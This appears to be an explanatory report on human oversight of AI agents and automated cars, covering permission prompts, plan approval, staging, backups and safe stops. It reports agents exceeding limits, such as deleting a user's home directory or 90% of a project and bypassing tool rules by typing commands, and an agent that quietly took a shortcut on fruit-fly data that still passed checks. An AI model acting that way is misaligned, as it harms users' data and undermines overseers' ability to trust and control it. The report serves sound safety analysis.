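An alert has an advantage over a recommendation because the doctor chooses first. The doctor has to work out what the patient needs, and the software shows a warning only if it finds a problem with that choice, much like the safety net in the German mammography system. With a recommendation, the doctor starts from the software's choice and has to look for reasons to disagree.

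### One recommendation or several hypotheses

Some designers have tried to keep people thinking by removing the recommendation. The user proposes an answer, and the software shows evidence for and against it. de Vries and colleagues compared this approach with ordinary advice, using X-rays of children's broken forearms. One version of their software recommended a single diagnosis and treatment and explained why. The other let users test and compare several hypotheses without recommending any.

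Eleven doctors and ten medical students tried both versions. Medical experts had written the software's responses in advance and made them wrong in three of the 12 cases. The researchers expected the version to affect doctors and students differently, but found no statistically significant differences in accuracy, confidence or trust.

The experiment had only 21 participants, so it could easily have missed a real difference. The results weakly suggest that students did worse on the misleading cases when they had to test hypotheses themselves, while doctors did not. If a larger study confirmed this, it would be evidence against the idea that giving people more of the choice always helps. Someone who doesn't know which hypotheses are plausible may not benefit from being free to test them. An engineer who joined the database company last week might be better off with a recommendation, or with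 a colleague who knows the finance team.

### Choosing and ratifying

Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, argue that designers often automate a decision when they only mean to support it. If the software analyses the case and presents an answer, the person starts from that answer and looks for reasons to accept it. The person is still officially the decision-maker but in practice supervises the software's decision.

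Holmberg and colleagues think that asking people to record their own judgment first only partly helps, because people still have to make sense of an answer they didn't help produce. They suggest adding friction earlier, such as software that asks questions about the person's reasoning without offering a conclusion. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't test whether this leads to better decisions.

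Whether an engineer chooses or only ratifies depends partly on what the screen shows. An engineer who sees "Delete finance database? Yes/No" can refuse, but nothing prompts them to think about archiving. The company could instead show what keeping, archiving and deleting would each cost, what would happen under each if somebody needed the data, and which facts are missing. It could hide the agent's preference until the engineer has picked an option. The engineer also has to be free to pick any option, without a storage savings target that only deletion can meet.

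Choosing takes longer than clicking "yes". At three minutes each, choosing for all 1,000 databases would take 50 hours. Choosing for only the 65 that the second program flagged would take just over three hours, plus the time spent checking the facts. The engineer's choice is also most valuable for those 65, because the evidence about them conflicts and the agent is more likely to be wrong.

The company can test whether its engineers make their own decisions or just approve the agent's. It could give two groups the same evidence about the same databases, but tell one group that the agent recommends deletion and the other that it recommends archiving. If the groups make very different decisions, the recommendation strongly influences them. The company could then keep the recommendation the same and change a fact, such as by adding a record that someone opened each database last April. Engineers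 who are weighing the options should then delete fewer of these databases. If they delete just as many, they are only approving the agent's choice, and the company would lose little protection by letting the agent choose alone.

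## Reserving execution

If its engineer is only approving the agent's choices, the database company might stop reserving choice and keep control of just the last step, so that the agent can't delete anything until a person acts. There are three ways to do this:

- The human *performs* the action. The agent has no password for deleting databases, so the engineer deletes each one.
- The human *approves each action*. The agent prepares a deletion and waits for a yes.
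- The human *approves a plan*. The agent lists everything it intends to do, the engineer approves the list, and the agent carries it out without asking again.

People often confuse these arrangements. A policy that "a human must authorise deletions" allows any of them, but an engineer might spend a minute on each of 1,000 databases under one arrangement and a minute on all 1,000 together under another.

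### The last chance to stop an error

The best argument for reserving execution is that if the agent misreads the logs or chooses badly, the databases are safe until it acts. A person who controls execution can therefore stop errors from every earlier function, and the company doesn't have to predict where they will occur. This control is also fairly easy to enforce, because withholding a password from an agent is easier than confirming that an engineer thought about the evidence.

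Sometimes, though, harm comes before the final action. Agents open files and run commands to gather information, which can expose secrets, and a person can't undo a leak by refusing the agent's next request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. Of the 207 that described actual harm or a demonstrated attack, about 17% involved leaked secrets such as passwords.

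The main argument against relying on this control is that the approver comes in at the end and usually knows the least about the task. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the approver has to judge each step as an expert would, foresee its side effects, and keep track of the agent's plan, current state and past actions. Most approvers have been doing something else while the agent worked. Like the engineer approving the finance deletion, they may see no reason to refuse.

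### How permission prompts work

A coding agent runs inside a program, called a *harness*, that carries out the model's requests on the user's computer. The harness can stop before a request and ask the user for permission. Zhong and colleagues compared six popular harnesses and found three kinds of control:

- *Rules for built-in tools* cover common operations such as reading or editing a file. By default, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot asked before changing a project file, while Codex, OpenCode and Cursor did not.
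- *Filters on typed commands* compare the text of a command with a list of patterns, then allow it, block it or ask.
- *Sandboxes* limit which files a command can reach. When a command fails inside the sandbox, many harnesses offer to run it again outside.

The filters check the wording of a command rather than its effect, so an agent that can't delete a file with one command can often use another. In 77 of the 290 reports, the agent could get around a rule on the built-in tools by typing a command instead.

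The user also has to guess a request's effect from its wording. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. When a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file, Codex requested permission to run a dense line of code and offered the option "Yes, and don't ask again" for that editing command. Someone who chose that option to save time would also be approving later edits they hadn't seen.

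Computer-use agents, which operate websites and other software through the screen, make similar requests. When OpenAI launched its ChatGPT agent in 2025, it promised that the agent would ask before "actions of consequence" and that users could take over the browser at any time. The agent must therefore recognise which actions are consequential, the same difficulty Feng and colleagues raised about approvers.

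Developers of coding agents have started to let software approve actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. Claude then looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness returns to manual approval. OpenAI's Codex has a comparable feature, which Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes as a separate agent that reviews requests to cross a boundary.

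### How often people say yes

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how people use these controls. The figures on experience come from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), and the rest come from the company's article on auto mode.

| What users of Claude Code do | Share |
|---|---|
| Approve a permission prompt | 97% of prompts |
| Reject a plan | 39% of plans |
| Start with permission checks switched off | 25% of interactive sessions |
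| Approve everything automatically, new users | About 20% of sessions |
| Approve everything automatically, after 750 sessions | Over 40% of sessions |
| Interrupt the agent, after about 10 sessions | 5% of turns |
| Interrupt the agent, more experienced users | About 9% of turns |

People may approve 97% of prompts because most of the proposed actions are safe, so the approval rate doesn't prove that they are careless. Likewise, a high override rate doesn't prove that doctors are misusing alerts. Experienced users interrupt the agent more often, which suggests that they still pay some attention. But part of the increase may be a change of method, since users who no longer get prompts have to interrupt the agent to refuse an action. Experienced users are also the ones who kept using the product, so they may have differed from the others from the start.

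To find out whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. During each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused only 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89%. Testers stopped only six commands that the classifier had allowed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the share blocked to just 89.6%.

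This is strong evidence against asking people to approve every command, though it comes from a company with a product to sell. The testers worked in a test environment, where they had no files of their own to lose. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the test doesn't show whether a database's owner would spot a deletion that looks sensible but isn't. The published comparison also doesn't show how often the classifier blocks safe commands.

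Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

People did much better in a browser game about approving agents' commands. Scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports that players missed about a third of the threats over 40,000 plays. They presumably expected threats, whereas Anthropic's testers were trying to finish a coding task. Attention therefore seems to matter a lot, but attentive people can still lack the information they need. One of the game's disputed commands gave the agent access to a settings file where only some programmers keep passwords, so the command could be harmless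 or could leak them.

Even people who carefully check an agent's work may approve its actions without a close look. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% did, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review.

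These are developers' own accounts of their habits. Those who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve several risky kinds of action, such as destructive commands, without scrutiny. Wu and colleagues suggest that seeing the changes gives people something concrete to check before they approve.

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, agrees that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's security results, and would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. This would bring back the simplest arrangement, in which a person has to perform the dangerous action. Similarly, Anthropic's classifier never approves sending code or secrets to outsiders, so users have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

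### Approving a plan

Users reject plans 13 times as often as they reject single actions, so approving plans seems a better use of their attention. A plan is in ordinary language, it arrives before the agent has done much work, and the user can compare it with what they wanted. Approving plans also suits the way people already work with agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people typically make most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most of the decisions about how to do it.

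But a user might reject a safe plan because they prefer a different design, so the 39% doesn't measure how well people detect errors.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) tested this more directly, with 248 people and a simulated assistant that ran on GPT-3.5, now a very old model. The assistant planned and carried out six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and exchanging currency. One group of participants could edit the plan, another could check and change each action, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither. Three of the plans were flawed, and between 73% and 97% of the people in each group trusted them.

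That overstates the problem a little, because the assistant completed one of the flawed plans correctly 78% of the time when nobody intervened. The currency task is more convincing. The user wanted two transactions, but the plan put both into one step, and the assistant could perform only one action per step. It never completed the task from the original plan. Even so, 80% to 89% of people trusted that plan when they saw it but couldn't edit it.

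Letting people edit the plan helped a little here, raising the success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%. But people also made good plans worse. The three correct plans started with the top quality score of 5 and averaged between 4.3 and 4.8 after editing.

In the travel task, by contrast, the plan was correct, but the assistant often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. It succeeded only 3% to 6% of the time when people couldn't check its actions, and 22% to 23% when they could. People couldn't prevent this error by approving the plan, because the assistant made it later.

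In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh use the term *goal-plan-execution gap* for the difference between what an agent is asked to do and what it does. An agent can misunderstand the goal when it writes the plan, then depart from the plan when it acts. Someone who approves the plan can catch a misunderstanding of the goal but not a departure from the plan, because the agent hasn't acted yet.

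Their example comes from a biology laboratory that was testing agents on data about fruit flies. The agent had to compare how fast the flies moved with a light on and with it off. The laboratory calculated an average for each fly, then averaged across the group, but the agent used one fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer fell within the accepted range, and the researchers found the shortcut only when they looked at how the agent had worked. An approver could have read a sound plan to average the flies' speeds and had no reason to object.

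Developers don't always allow for this gap. Mitchell and colleagues cite *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, which found that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes more careful developers, who keep the plan in front of the agent throughout the work because agents tend to lose direction. Some also have several agents draft the plan and use their disagreements to find its weak points.

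Asking an agent to improve its plan may not make the plan easier to judge. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary study, found that refining a plan could raise people's trust without clearly improving their ability to tell whether it was correct. Explanations improved their judgment, so an approver might do better to ask the agent why it chose each step.

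### The file called "~"

One incident that Zhong and colleagues collected shows how differently the three arrangements can perform. An agent tried to delete a file named "~" (a tilde). In the command language that these agents use, an unquoted tilde is shorthand for the user's home directory, which holds their personal files. The agent left out the quotation marks and deleted the home directory.

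The agent chose the right file and the right action, and erred only in execution. Having a human approve the plan would not have prevented the error, because "delete the file called ~" is a correct plan.

Requiring the user to approve the command might have helped. Someone who knew that "~" is shorthand for the home directory and read carefully would have refused. But to a user who wanted to delete a file called "~", a command to delete "~" would have looked right. A prompt that stated the effect, such as the deletion of 40,000 files, would have alarmed almost anybody.

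Having the user delete the file would probably have worked best if they had used an ordinary file window, where they would have clicked on that one file and deleted it. If they had pasted in the agent's command, they would still have lost everything.

Approving each action looks more useful in another incident, in which Cursor's agent deleted 90% of a user's project. A prompt before the deletion would have given the user a chance to stop it. But the user had switched off Cursor's protection against deletions so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and hadn't switched it back on.

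Zhong and colleagues count user review as a contributing cause in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't explain what would happen (some reports involved both). People rarely file a report when a prompt works, so we can't tell from these numbers how many deletions prompts have prevented.

### Reserving only what nobody can undo

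If people can't examine every action, one compromise is to ask them only about the irreversible ones. Some designers already do something similar. In *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, Macedo (2026) examined 50 reusable agent loops, which are instructions that tell an agent when to start, how to check its work and when to stop. Of these, 36% included human approval, mostly before actions that were destructive, financial, external or in live production systems. The loops came from one public catalogue and Macedo classified them alone, so this is limited evidence of what some designers think is worth a person's time, and it doesn't show whether the approvals work.

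The rule would save people a lot of attention. In February 2026, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its developer interface were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 1,000 actions would ask a human about roughly eight of them. But Claude made this estimate by judging each action separately, and this method will tend to miss two kinds of harm.

One is harm that builds up from small steps. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers had noticed their code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain over time. A developer can easily undo any one of an agent's edits on the day it is made, but six months later hundreds of other edits may depend on it, and rewriting the program could take less work than repairing it. The agent never took an irreversible action, so the rule never required it to ask. Asking about every edit probably wouldn't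 have helped either, because each one looked fine. Somebody has to check the combined effect of the edits, for example by reviewing the whole program after every 100.

The other is harm that people can undo at first but not later. The 30-day recovery period described earlier makes deleting the finance records reversible, so the agent doesn't need to ask. But the loss becomes permanent when the copy expires, without any further action by the agent and before anyone has noticed that the records are gone. Late discovery is fairly common. It happened in about 10% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell when the user noticed the harm.

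It can also be hard to tell, when an agent acts, whether the action is reversible. A command to reset a project destroys the programmer's recent work unless they have saved it. Uploading code is routine if the destination is private, but a leak if it is public. Anthropic changed its classifier to check whether work has been saved and whether the destination is public, because the command looks the same either way. Software practitioners studied in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) made similar distinctions, accepting a permission in one setting that they refused in another.

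The rule is still better than asking a human about every action, but it needs two additions. If the harness can't tell whether an action is reversible, it should treat the action as irreversible. The rule should also cover the expiry of a backup, even though people don't usually think of that as something the agent does.

### Making execution reversible

A company can also change which actions are irreversible. *Staging* holds an agent's changes in a separate copy until somebody accepts them. A *delay* puts time between the decision and the action, and a *backup* lets people restore what they have lost. All three let the agent keep working without asking for approval at every step.

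A good deal of the harm that agents have done to users' files was preventable. Among the reports where Zhong and colleagues knew whether the user could recover, 40% involved permanent loss, and in another 29% recovery took substantial effort. The researchers built YoloFS, a staging system that records what each command does to the user's files and lets the agent reverse its own mistakes. Only the user can make the changes final. For actions that nobody can reverse, such as reading a password file, YoloFS prompts the user first.

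They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden damaging side effects. The agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the damage looked to the agent like part of the task, but it stayed in the staging area, where the user could still reject it. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as usual, about 99% of the time, and interrupted the user less.

Staging improves on a permission prompt because the user sees effects instead of commands. A list of 40,000 deleted files would have revealed the mistake with the tilde. But the user still has to read the list, and in the survey by Wu and colleagues, 55% of developers found large changes across several files difficult to review. The tests of YoloFS show that users could reject the three remaining changes, but not that they would notice them.

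Each safeguard works against different errors. The table compares them on the tilde, the finance database, and a confidential email to the wrong customer.

| Safeguard | Home directory deleted by mistake | Finance database judged unused | Confidential email to the wrong customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human performs the action | Usually prevents it | Fails unless the person checks the facts | Prevents it if the person checks the address |
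| Human approves each action | Works if the prompt shows the effect | Fails unless the person checks the facts | Prevents it if the person checks the address |
| Human approves the plan | Fails | Fails unless the person checks the facts | Works only if the plan gives the address |
| Staging | Works if the person reads the list of changes | Fails, because the deletion looks intended | Works if the system can hold emails |
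| Delay | Works if someone looks in time | Works if the finance team hears in time | Works if someone looks in time |
| Backup | Restores the files | Restores the data until the backup expires | No help |

Most of these safeguards fail in the finance database case because the agent does exactly what it meant to do. Staging would show the engineer one deleted database, as expected. Delays and backups have an advantage because they give the people who need the data time to complain, even if the engineer notices nothing.

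Backups have limits. They must be stored where the agent can't delete them, but ordinary version control often keeps a project's history in a folder that the agent can change. A company also can't keep copies of personal data that the law requires it to erase. Restoring a database doesn't reverse a decision that somebody made while it was missing.

For the finance records, the simplest solution is a longer backup. If the company kept deleted databases in cheap storage for 13 months, the finance team would look for its records in the spring, find them missing and ask for them back. The company would save less on storage, and the agent would in effect be archiving everything. The company could then reserve permanent deletion for the engineer, who would know by then whether anyone had asked for the data.

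## Reserving monitoring and takeover

The company could also give its agent the whole job, including permanent deletion, and reserve only monitoring and takeover for the engineer. The agent would read, choose and act without asking, while the engineer would watch and step in only if something looked wrong.

This arrangement is attractive because a human stays in charge without holding up the work. Most of the evidence on whether that person notices errors in time to take over comes from driving. More than half of the new car models on sale in the United States in 2023 offered partial automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches. Researchers can film these drivers' eyes and count their crashes.

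### Where drivers look

*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled 41 studies with 1,482 participants. Each study compared partly automated driving with ordinary driving, and about half took place on real roads. The effects are in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Outcome | Average effect of partial automation |
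|---|---|
| Mental workload | No significant difference (0.04) |
| Looking away from the road | More (0.51) |
| Doing other things, such as texting | Slightly more (0.28) |

The result on where people look is the most reliable. It did not differ significantly between real roads and simulators, and the researchers found no sign of publication bias. The result on other activities is less reliable. Three simulator samples showed a large effect (0.76), but seven real-road samples showed an effect small enough to be chance (0.11), and there were signs of publication bias.

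Vasta and Biondi suggest that drivers look around to relieve boredom, but this doesn't fit well with their finding that supervising the car is about as demanding as driving it. An older review, *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (de Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014), offers a more mechanical explanation. According to research it cites, someone who steers has to look at the road and correct the car's course at least every three seconds. Adaptive cruise control handles only speed, so the driver still has to do this. When the car also steers, the driver no longer has to keep looking at the road to steer.

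The figures in the review fit this account. Drivers with adaptive cruise control completed 12% more tasks on an in-car screen than when driving manually, and 161% more when the car also steered. Automation frees some of a driver's attention, which may or may not go to the road. The review found that automation could improve situation awareness if drivers had a reason, or an instruction, to look for objects around them, but that awareness got worse when they did something else.

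### The crash in Tempe

Uber gave its test drivers that kind of instruction. It trained them for at least three weeks, including practice at spotting pedestrians who cross in the wrong place, and told them to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake. On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's cars was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, when it killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and a camera facing the operator.

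| Seconds before impact | What the car perceived | What the car did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Nothing yet | Drove at 44 mph | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | A "vehicle", not in its path | Kept going | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | "Other" or "vehicle", alternately, not in its path | Kept going | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | A "bicycle", not in its path | Kept going | Still looking down |
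| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in its lane | Planned to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | A "bicycle", directly in its path | Held off braking for one second, without an alert | Looked up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | The same | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | The same | Handed over control | Turned the wheel |

The car's sensors detected the woman early enough, but its software never classified her as a pedestrian because Uber had not designed it to expect people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been. It therefore treated her as a stationary object or as a vehicle travelling along the next lane, when she was walking steadily into the car's path.

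Uber had also limited the car's emergency response. Its engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so the software waited for one second when it detected a need for hard braking. That gave it time to check the hazard, or the operator time to act, but the system did not alert the operator when the wait began. If the car could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limit, it sounded an alert and slowed gently, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact.

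The Volvo that Uber had converted came with its own emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming the car's sensors worked perfectly. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, compared with 39 mph in the real crash.

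The operator spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She had a clear view of the woman from at least 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked hard would have needed roughly 51 metres to stop. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

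The operator had covered the same route 73 times with the car driving. Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one about five months before the crash. Managers seldom reviewed the videos of their operators, although they had caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy in under a year. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's weak oversight of its operators as a contributing factor.

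The human safeguard failed, and Uber's reliance on the operator had also led it to limit what the car would do in an emergency. A human monitor can make a system more dangerous if designers rely on that person instead of including a machine safeguard that would have worked.

### How far a car travels during a takeover

The same operator had successfully taken control 19 minutes before the crash. The car sounded an alert that its system was disengaging, and three seconds later she was driving. In the crash, the alert sounded a fifth of a second before the collision.

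At 30 metres a second, or about 67 mph, a car travels 90 metres if the driver takes three seconds to start braking. Braking at the limit Uber had set, 7 metres per second squared, would take another 64 metres, so the car would need about 154 metres to stop. If the driver took six seconds, the car would travel 180 metres before braking began.

Uber's laser sensor could detect objects a little over 100 metres away, and its long-range radar could detect them up to 180 metres away. At motorway speed, an alert based on the laser alone would probably come too late for a three-second takeover, even if the software understood the object immediately. With the radar, the software would have less than a second to understand the object. In Tempe, the software took 4.4 seconds after first detecting the woman to recognise an emergency.

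One takeover by one person can't establish an average, and hers came at an easy moment. Even after taking the wheel, someone who has been reading or watching a film still has to work out what is happening on the road.

Conditional automation (Level 3) is meant to solve this problem by having the car keep driving for several seconds after it signals the driver to take over. This can work for predictable limits, such as the end of a mapped route. It doesn't help with a hazard that the car hasn't recognised, because the car won't give the signal.

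### Checking that the driver is watching

Carmakers have responded by monitoring drivers. Ford's BlueCruise lets people drive hands-free on some roads while a camera tracks their eyes, and the car warns them if they look away for too long. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes from early 2024 in which cars using this system hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph and killed three people. Neither the driver nor the car braked or steered before impact in either crash.

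In San Antonio, the driver repeatedly looked at the car's touchscreen. Ford's system restarted its warning timer whenever the driver glanced back at the road, so a driver could look away for most of a journey without triggering a warning. In Philadelphia, the driver was impaired, speeding and probably using a phone. The camera could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in the same line of sight.

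A company that checks whether its engineer is watching an agent could make the same mistake. Software can record that the engineer has the activity log open or is scrolling through it, but the engineer may still be thinking about something else. Eye-tracking is a closer measure of attention because it records where people look, but the Philadelphia driver could have passed that test too.

The drivers just ahead in both cases saw the stationary vehicles and swerved around them, which is what monitoring is supposed to achieve. One driver then lost control and hit a barrier.

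### Letting the machine watch the human

If supervised automation prevents crashes, cars that have it should crash less. Cicchino (2024) tested this in *Convenience or safety system?*, using police reports from 17 US states. The study was for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund. One part compared Nissan Rogues with different equipment. IIHS (2024) gives the results for crashes in which the Rogue ran into the vehicle in front.

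| Equipment | Fewer front-to-rear crashes than with no crash-avoidance system |
|---|---|
| Collision warning and automatic emergency braking | 49% |
| The same, plus adaptive cruise control | 54% |
| Partial automation | 62% |

Cicchino concluded that there was no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, despite the apparent benefit in the last row. The difference was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little use for the system and its steering works only behind another car. It was greatest in the dark, and cars with partial automation were more likely to have better headlights. BMWs with partial automation also had no significant reduction in crashes caused by drifting out of a lane.

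The study could not determine whether drivers had switched the system on when they crashed. Its newest cars were from 2019, so a later system might do better. The study also doesn't show that partial automation causes crashes. Supervised driving may be about as safe as ordinary driving in a car with the same emergency braking, but then automating most of the task would still have brought little safety benefit.

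Automatic emergency braking reverses these roles. The human drives, and the machine watches for an imminent collision and brakes if the driver doesn't. The newest figures come from IIHS's sister organisation, which compared insurance claims for Mazdas built between 2015 and 2023. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) reports that emergency braking with a collision warning reduced claims for damage to other people's property by 13% and claims for injuries to other people by 9%. The largest bundle of driver assistance features reduced property claims by 39%.

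That bundle included adaptive cruise control and better versions of emergency braking, so the 39% can't be attributed to any one feature. Claims also include many bumps in car parks, which helps explain why the percentages are smaller than those for the Nissans. An alert for tired or distracted drivers added no measurable benefit, possibly because it rarely came on.

With automatic emergency braking, people and machines each do what they are good at. Driving requires frequent small actions, which keep a person's eyes on the road, while a sensor cannot get bored and can monitor for years before an emergency occurs. If the machine misses something, there is still a driver who has been paying attention. The braking has limits, though, and the Fords' system probably could not handle the stationary vehicles in the two BlueCruise crashes, which happened at high speed and at night.

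The database company could copy this arrangement by having its engineer choose and delete databases while a program blocks the deletion of any database that someone has opened in the past 13 months. This would protect the finance records even if the engineer was careless, but the company would lose most of the time savings from using an agent.

### Taxis with nobody at the wheel

Waymo has gone further than any carmaker in removing the human from monitoring and takeover. Its taxis have no driver, and remote staff can respond to a car's requests for guidance but are not its immediate fallback. If the car cannot continue, it has to stop on its own.

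The best independent comparison with human drivers is IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Companies have to report minor scrapes that ordinary drivers never mention, so the researchers kept only the crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo publishes its own comparison, which is more recent and covers more driving. Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026) reports that Waymo updated its total in September to 271 million miles and 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's percentage. The most detailed breakdown is on Waymo's safety page and covers driving through March.

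| | IIHS | Waymo, to March 2026 | Waymo, September 2026 update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | About 50 million, 2021–24 | 220.6 million | 271 million |
| Compared with | 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same places | Local human crash rates, adjusted for where Waymo drives | Human benchmark |
| All police-reportable crashes | 68% fewer | Not in the main comparison | Not in the main comparison |
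| Crashes with any injury | 81% fewer | 82% fewer | 82% fewer |
| Crashes with serious injury or death | Not given | 94% fewer | 95% fewer, according to the headline figure |

The last of these figures comes from Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). The agreement on injury crashes is reassuring because the two organisations prepared the data differently. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this adjustment, its cars would still have had roughly three quarters fewer injury crashes than humans.

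Some of the remaining differences could make Waymo look safer than it is. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) finds that Waymo's cars drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger, when there is nobody inside to be hurt. This matters less for the 68% figure, which includes crashes without injuries. The cars keep to city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), so the results may not hold elsewhere. IIHS's figures range from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

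The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo's cars are much safer than the drivers who now use those roads, but this doesn't prove that they are safer than a sober, attentive driver. The figures also don't measure how much the remote staff contribute.

### When removing the monitor makes sense

This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of removing the human, because a Waymo also has different software and sensors from the Uber car, and its makers spent years preparing it to drive alone. IIHS found 25 police-reportable crashes in which a Waymo had a human supervisor, but its study had no mileage for supervised driving, so it can't be used to determine whether the supervisors helped.

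An invented example shows what would have to be true for removing the human monitor to improve safety. Suppose a car's software mishandles 100 dangerous situations, each of which would otherwise end in a crash. An inattentive monitor alone prevents 40 crashes, leaving 60. A good automatic stop alone prevents 80, leaving 20. If the car has both and they fail independently, only 12 crashes remain. Replacing the monitor with the automatic stop makes the car safer only because of the stop, and keeping the poor monitor as well would make it safer still.

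Removing the monitor helps when having one causes harm that these numbers don't include. The person might take over from a car that was driving well and cause a crash. Or, in something close to what happened at Uber, the company might never build a good automatic stop while it can cite the human in the driver's seat as a safeguard, an excuse it would lose if it had to send its cars out empty.

But if a company removes the monitor and does not replace them, all 100 situations end badly. Taking the operator out of Uber's car would not have saved the woman in Tempe. The driverless record therefore supports the claim that a company may do better without a poor monitor if the machine can stop safely by itself.

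A *safe stop* is a state that the machine can reach without human help and in which little gets worse while it waits. For a car, this usually means standing somewhere out of the way, because a stationary car can still block others. According to thevergetoday.pages.dev (2026), a driverless Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March, and delays like this rarely appear in crash data. The car also has to detect that it needs to stop, which Uber's car did far too late.

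### Which agents can stop safely

Software agents are often easier to interrupt safely than moving vehicles, because a program can pause in the middle of its work. The database agent, for example, can stop between two deletions without putting the remaining databases at risk. Stopping doesn't restore what the agent has already deleted, but it prevents further deletions.

A bank transfer is harder to interrupt safely. Suppose an agent moves £10,000 between two accounts by subtracting it from one and adding it to the other, and someone switches the agent off between the two steps. The money has left the first account but not reached the second. A person who takes over may see that it hasn't arrived and send it again, and if the first payment was only delayed, the customer pays twice.

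Banks' software can avoid this within one database by treating both steps as a single *transaction*, which either completes or changes nothing. An agent that uses such a transaction can stop at any point, because the database cancels an unfinished one. When the money goes to another bank, no single database holds both accounts. The agent then needs to record each payment before sending it and give it a unique reference, so that the receiving bank can recognise and ignore a repeated request. A halt may still leave it unclear whether the payment went through, but a person can find out without risking a second payment.

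Whether an agent can safely stop partway through a data migration depends on the order of the work. Suppose a shop's agent is moving a million customer records to a new system and stops after 600,000. If it deleted each record from the old system after moving it, neither system is complete, and staff will fail to find some customers whichever one they use. If it copied the records and left the old system running, the shop can keep using that system while an engineer investigates.

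That works only until the shop switches to the new system. From then on, new orders exist only there, and going back would lose them. So the agent should stop and check the whole copy before the switch, and the company could reserve the switch for a person. The company might also send new orders to both systems for a week so that it can still return to the old one.

Some agents cannot be stopped safely. If an agent defending a network is paused, for example, an intruder can carry on. Its designers could give it a simpler fallback, such as disconnecting the affected computers, but in a hospital this might cut staff off from patients' records. When neither pausing nor the fallback is safe, the organisation needs either someone who is already following events and has practised taking over, or a second defensive system that does not depend on the first.

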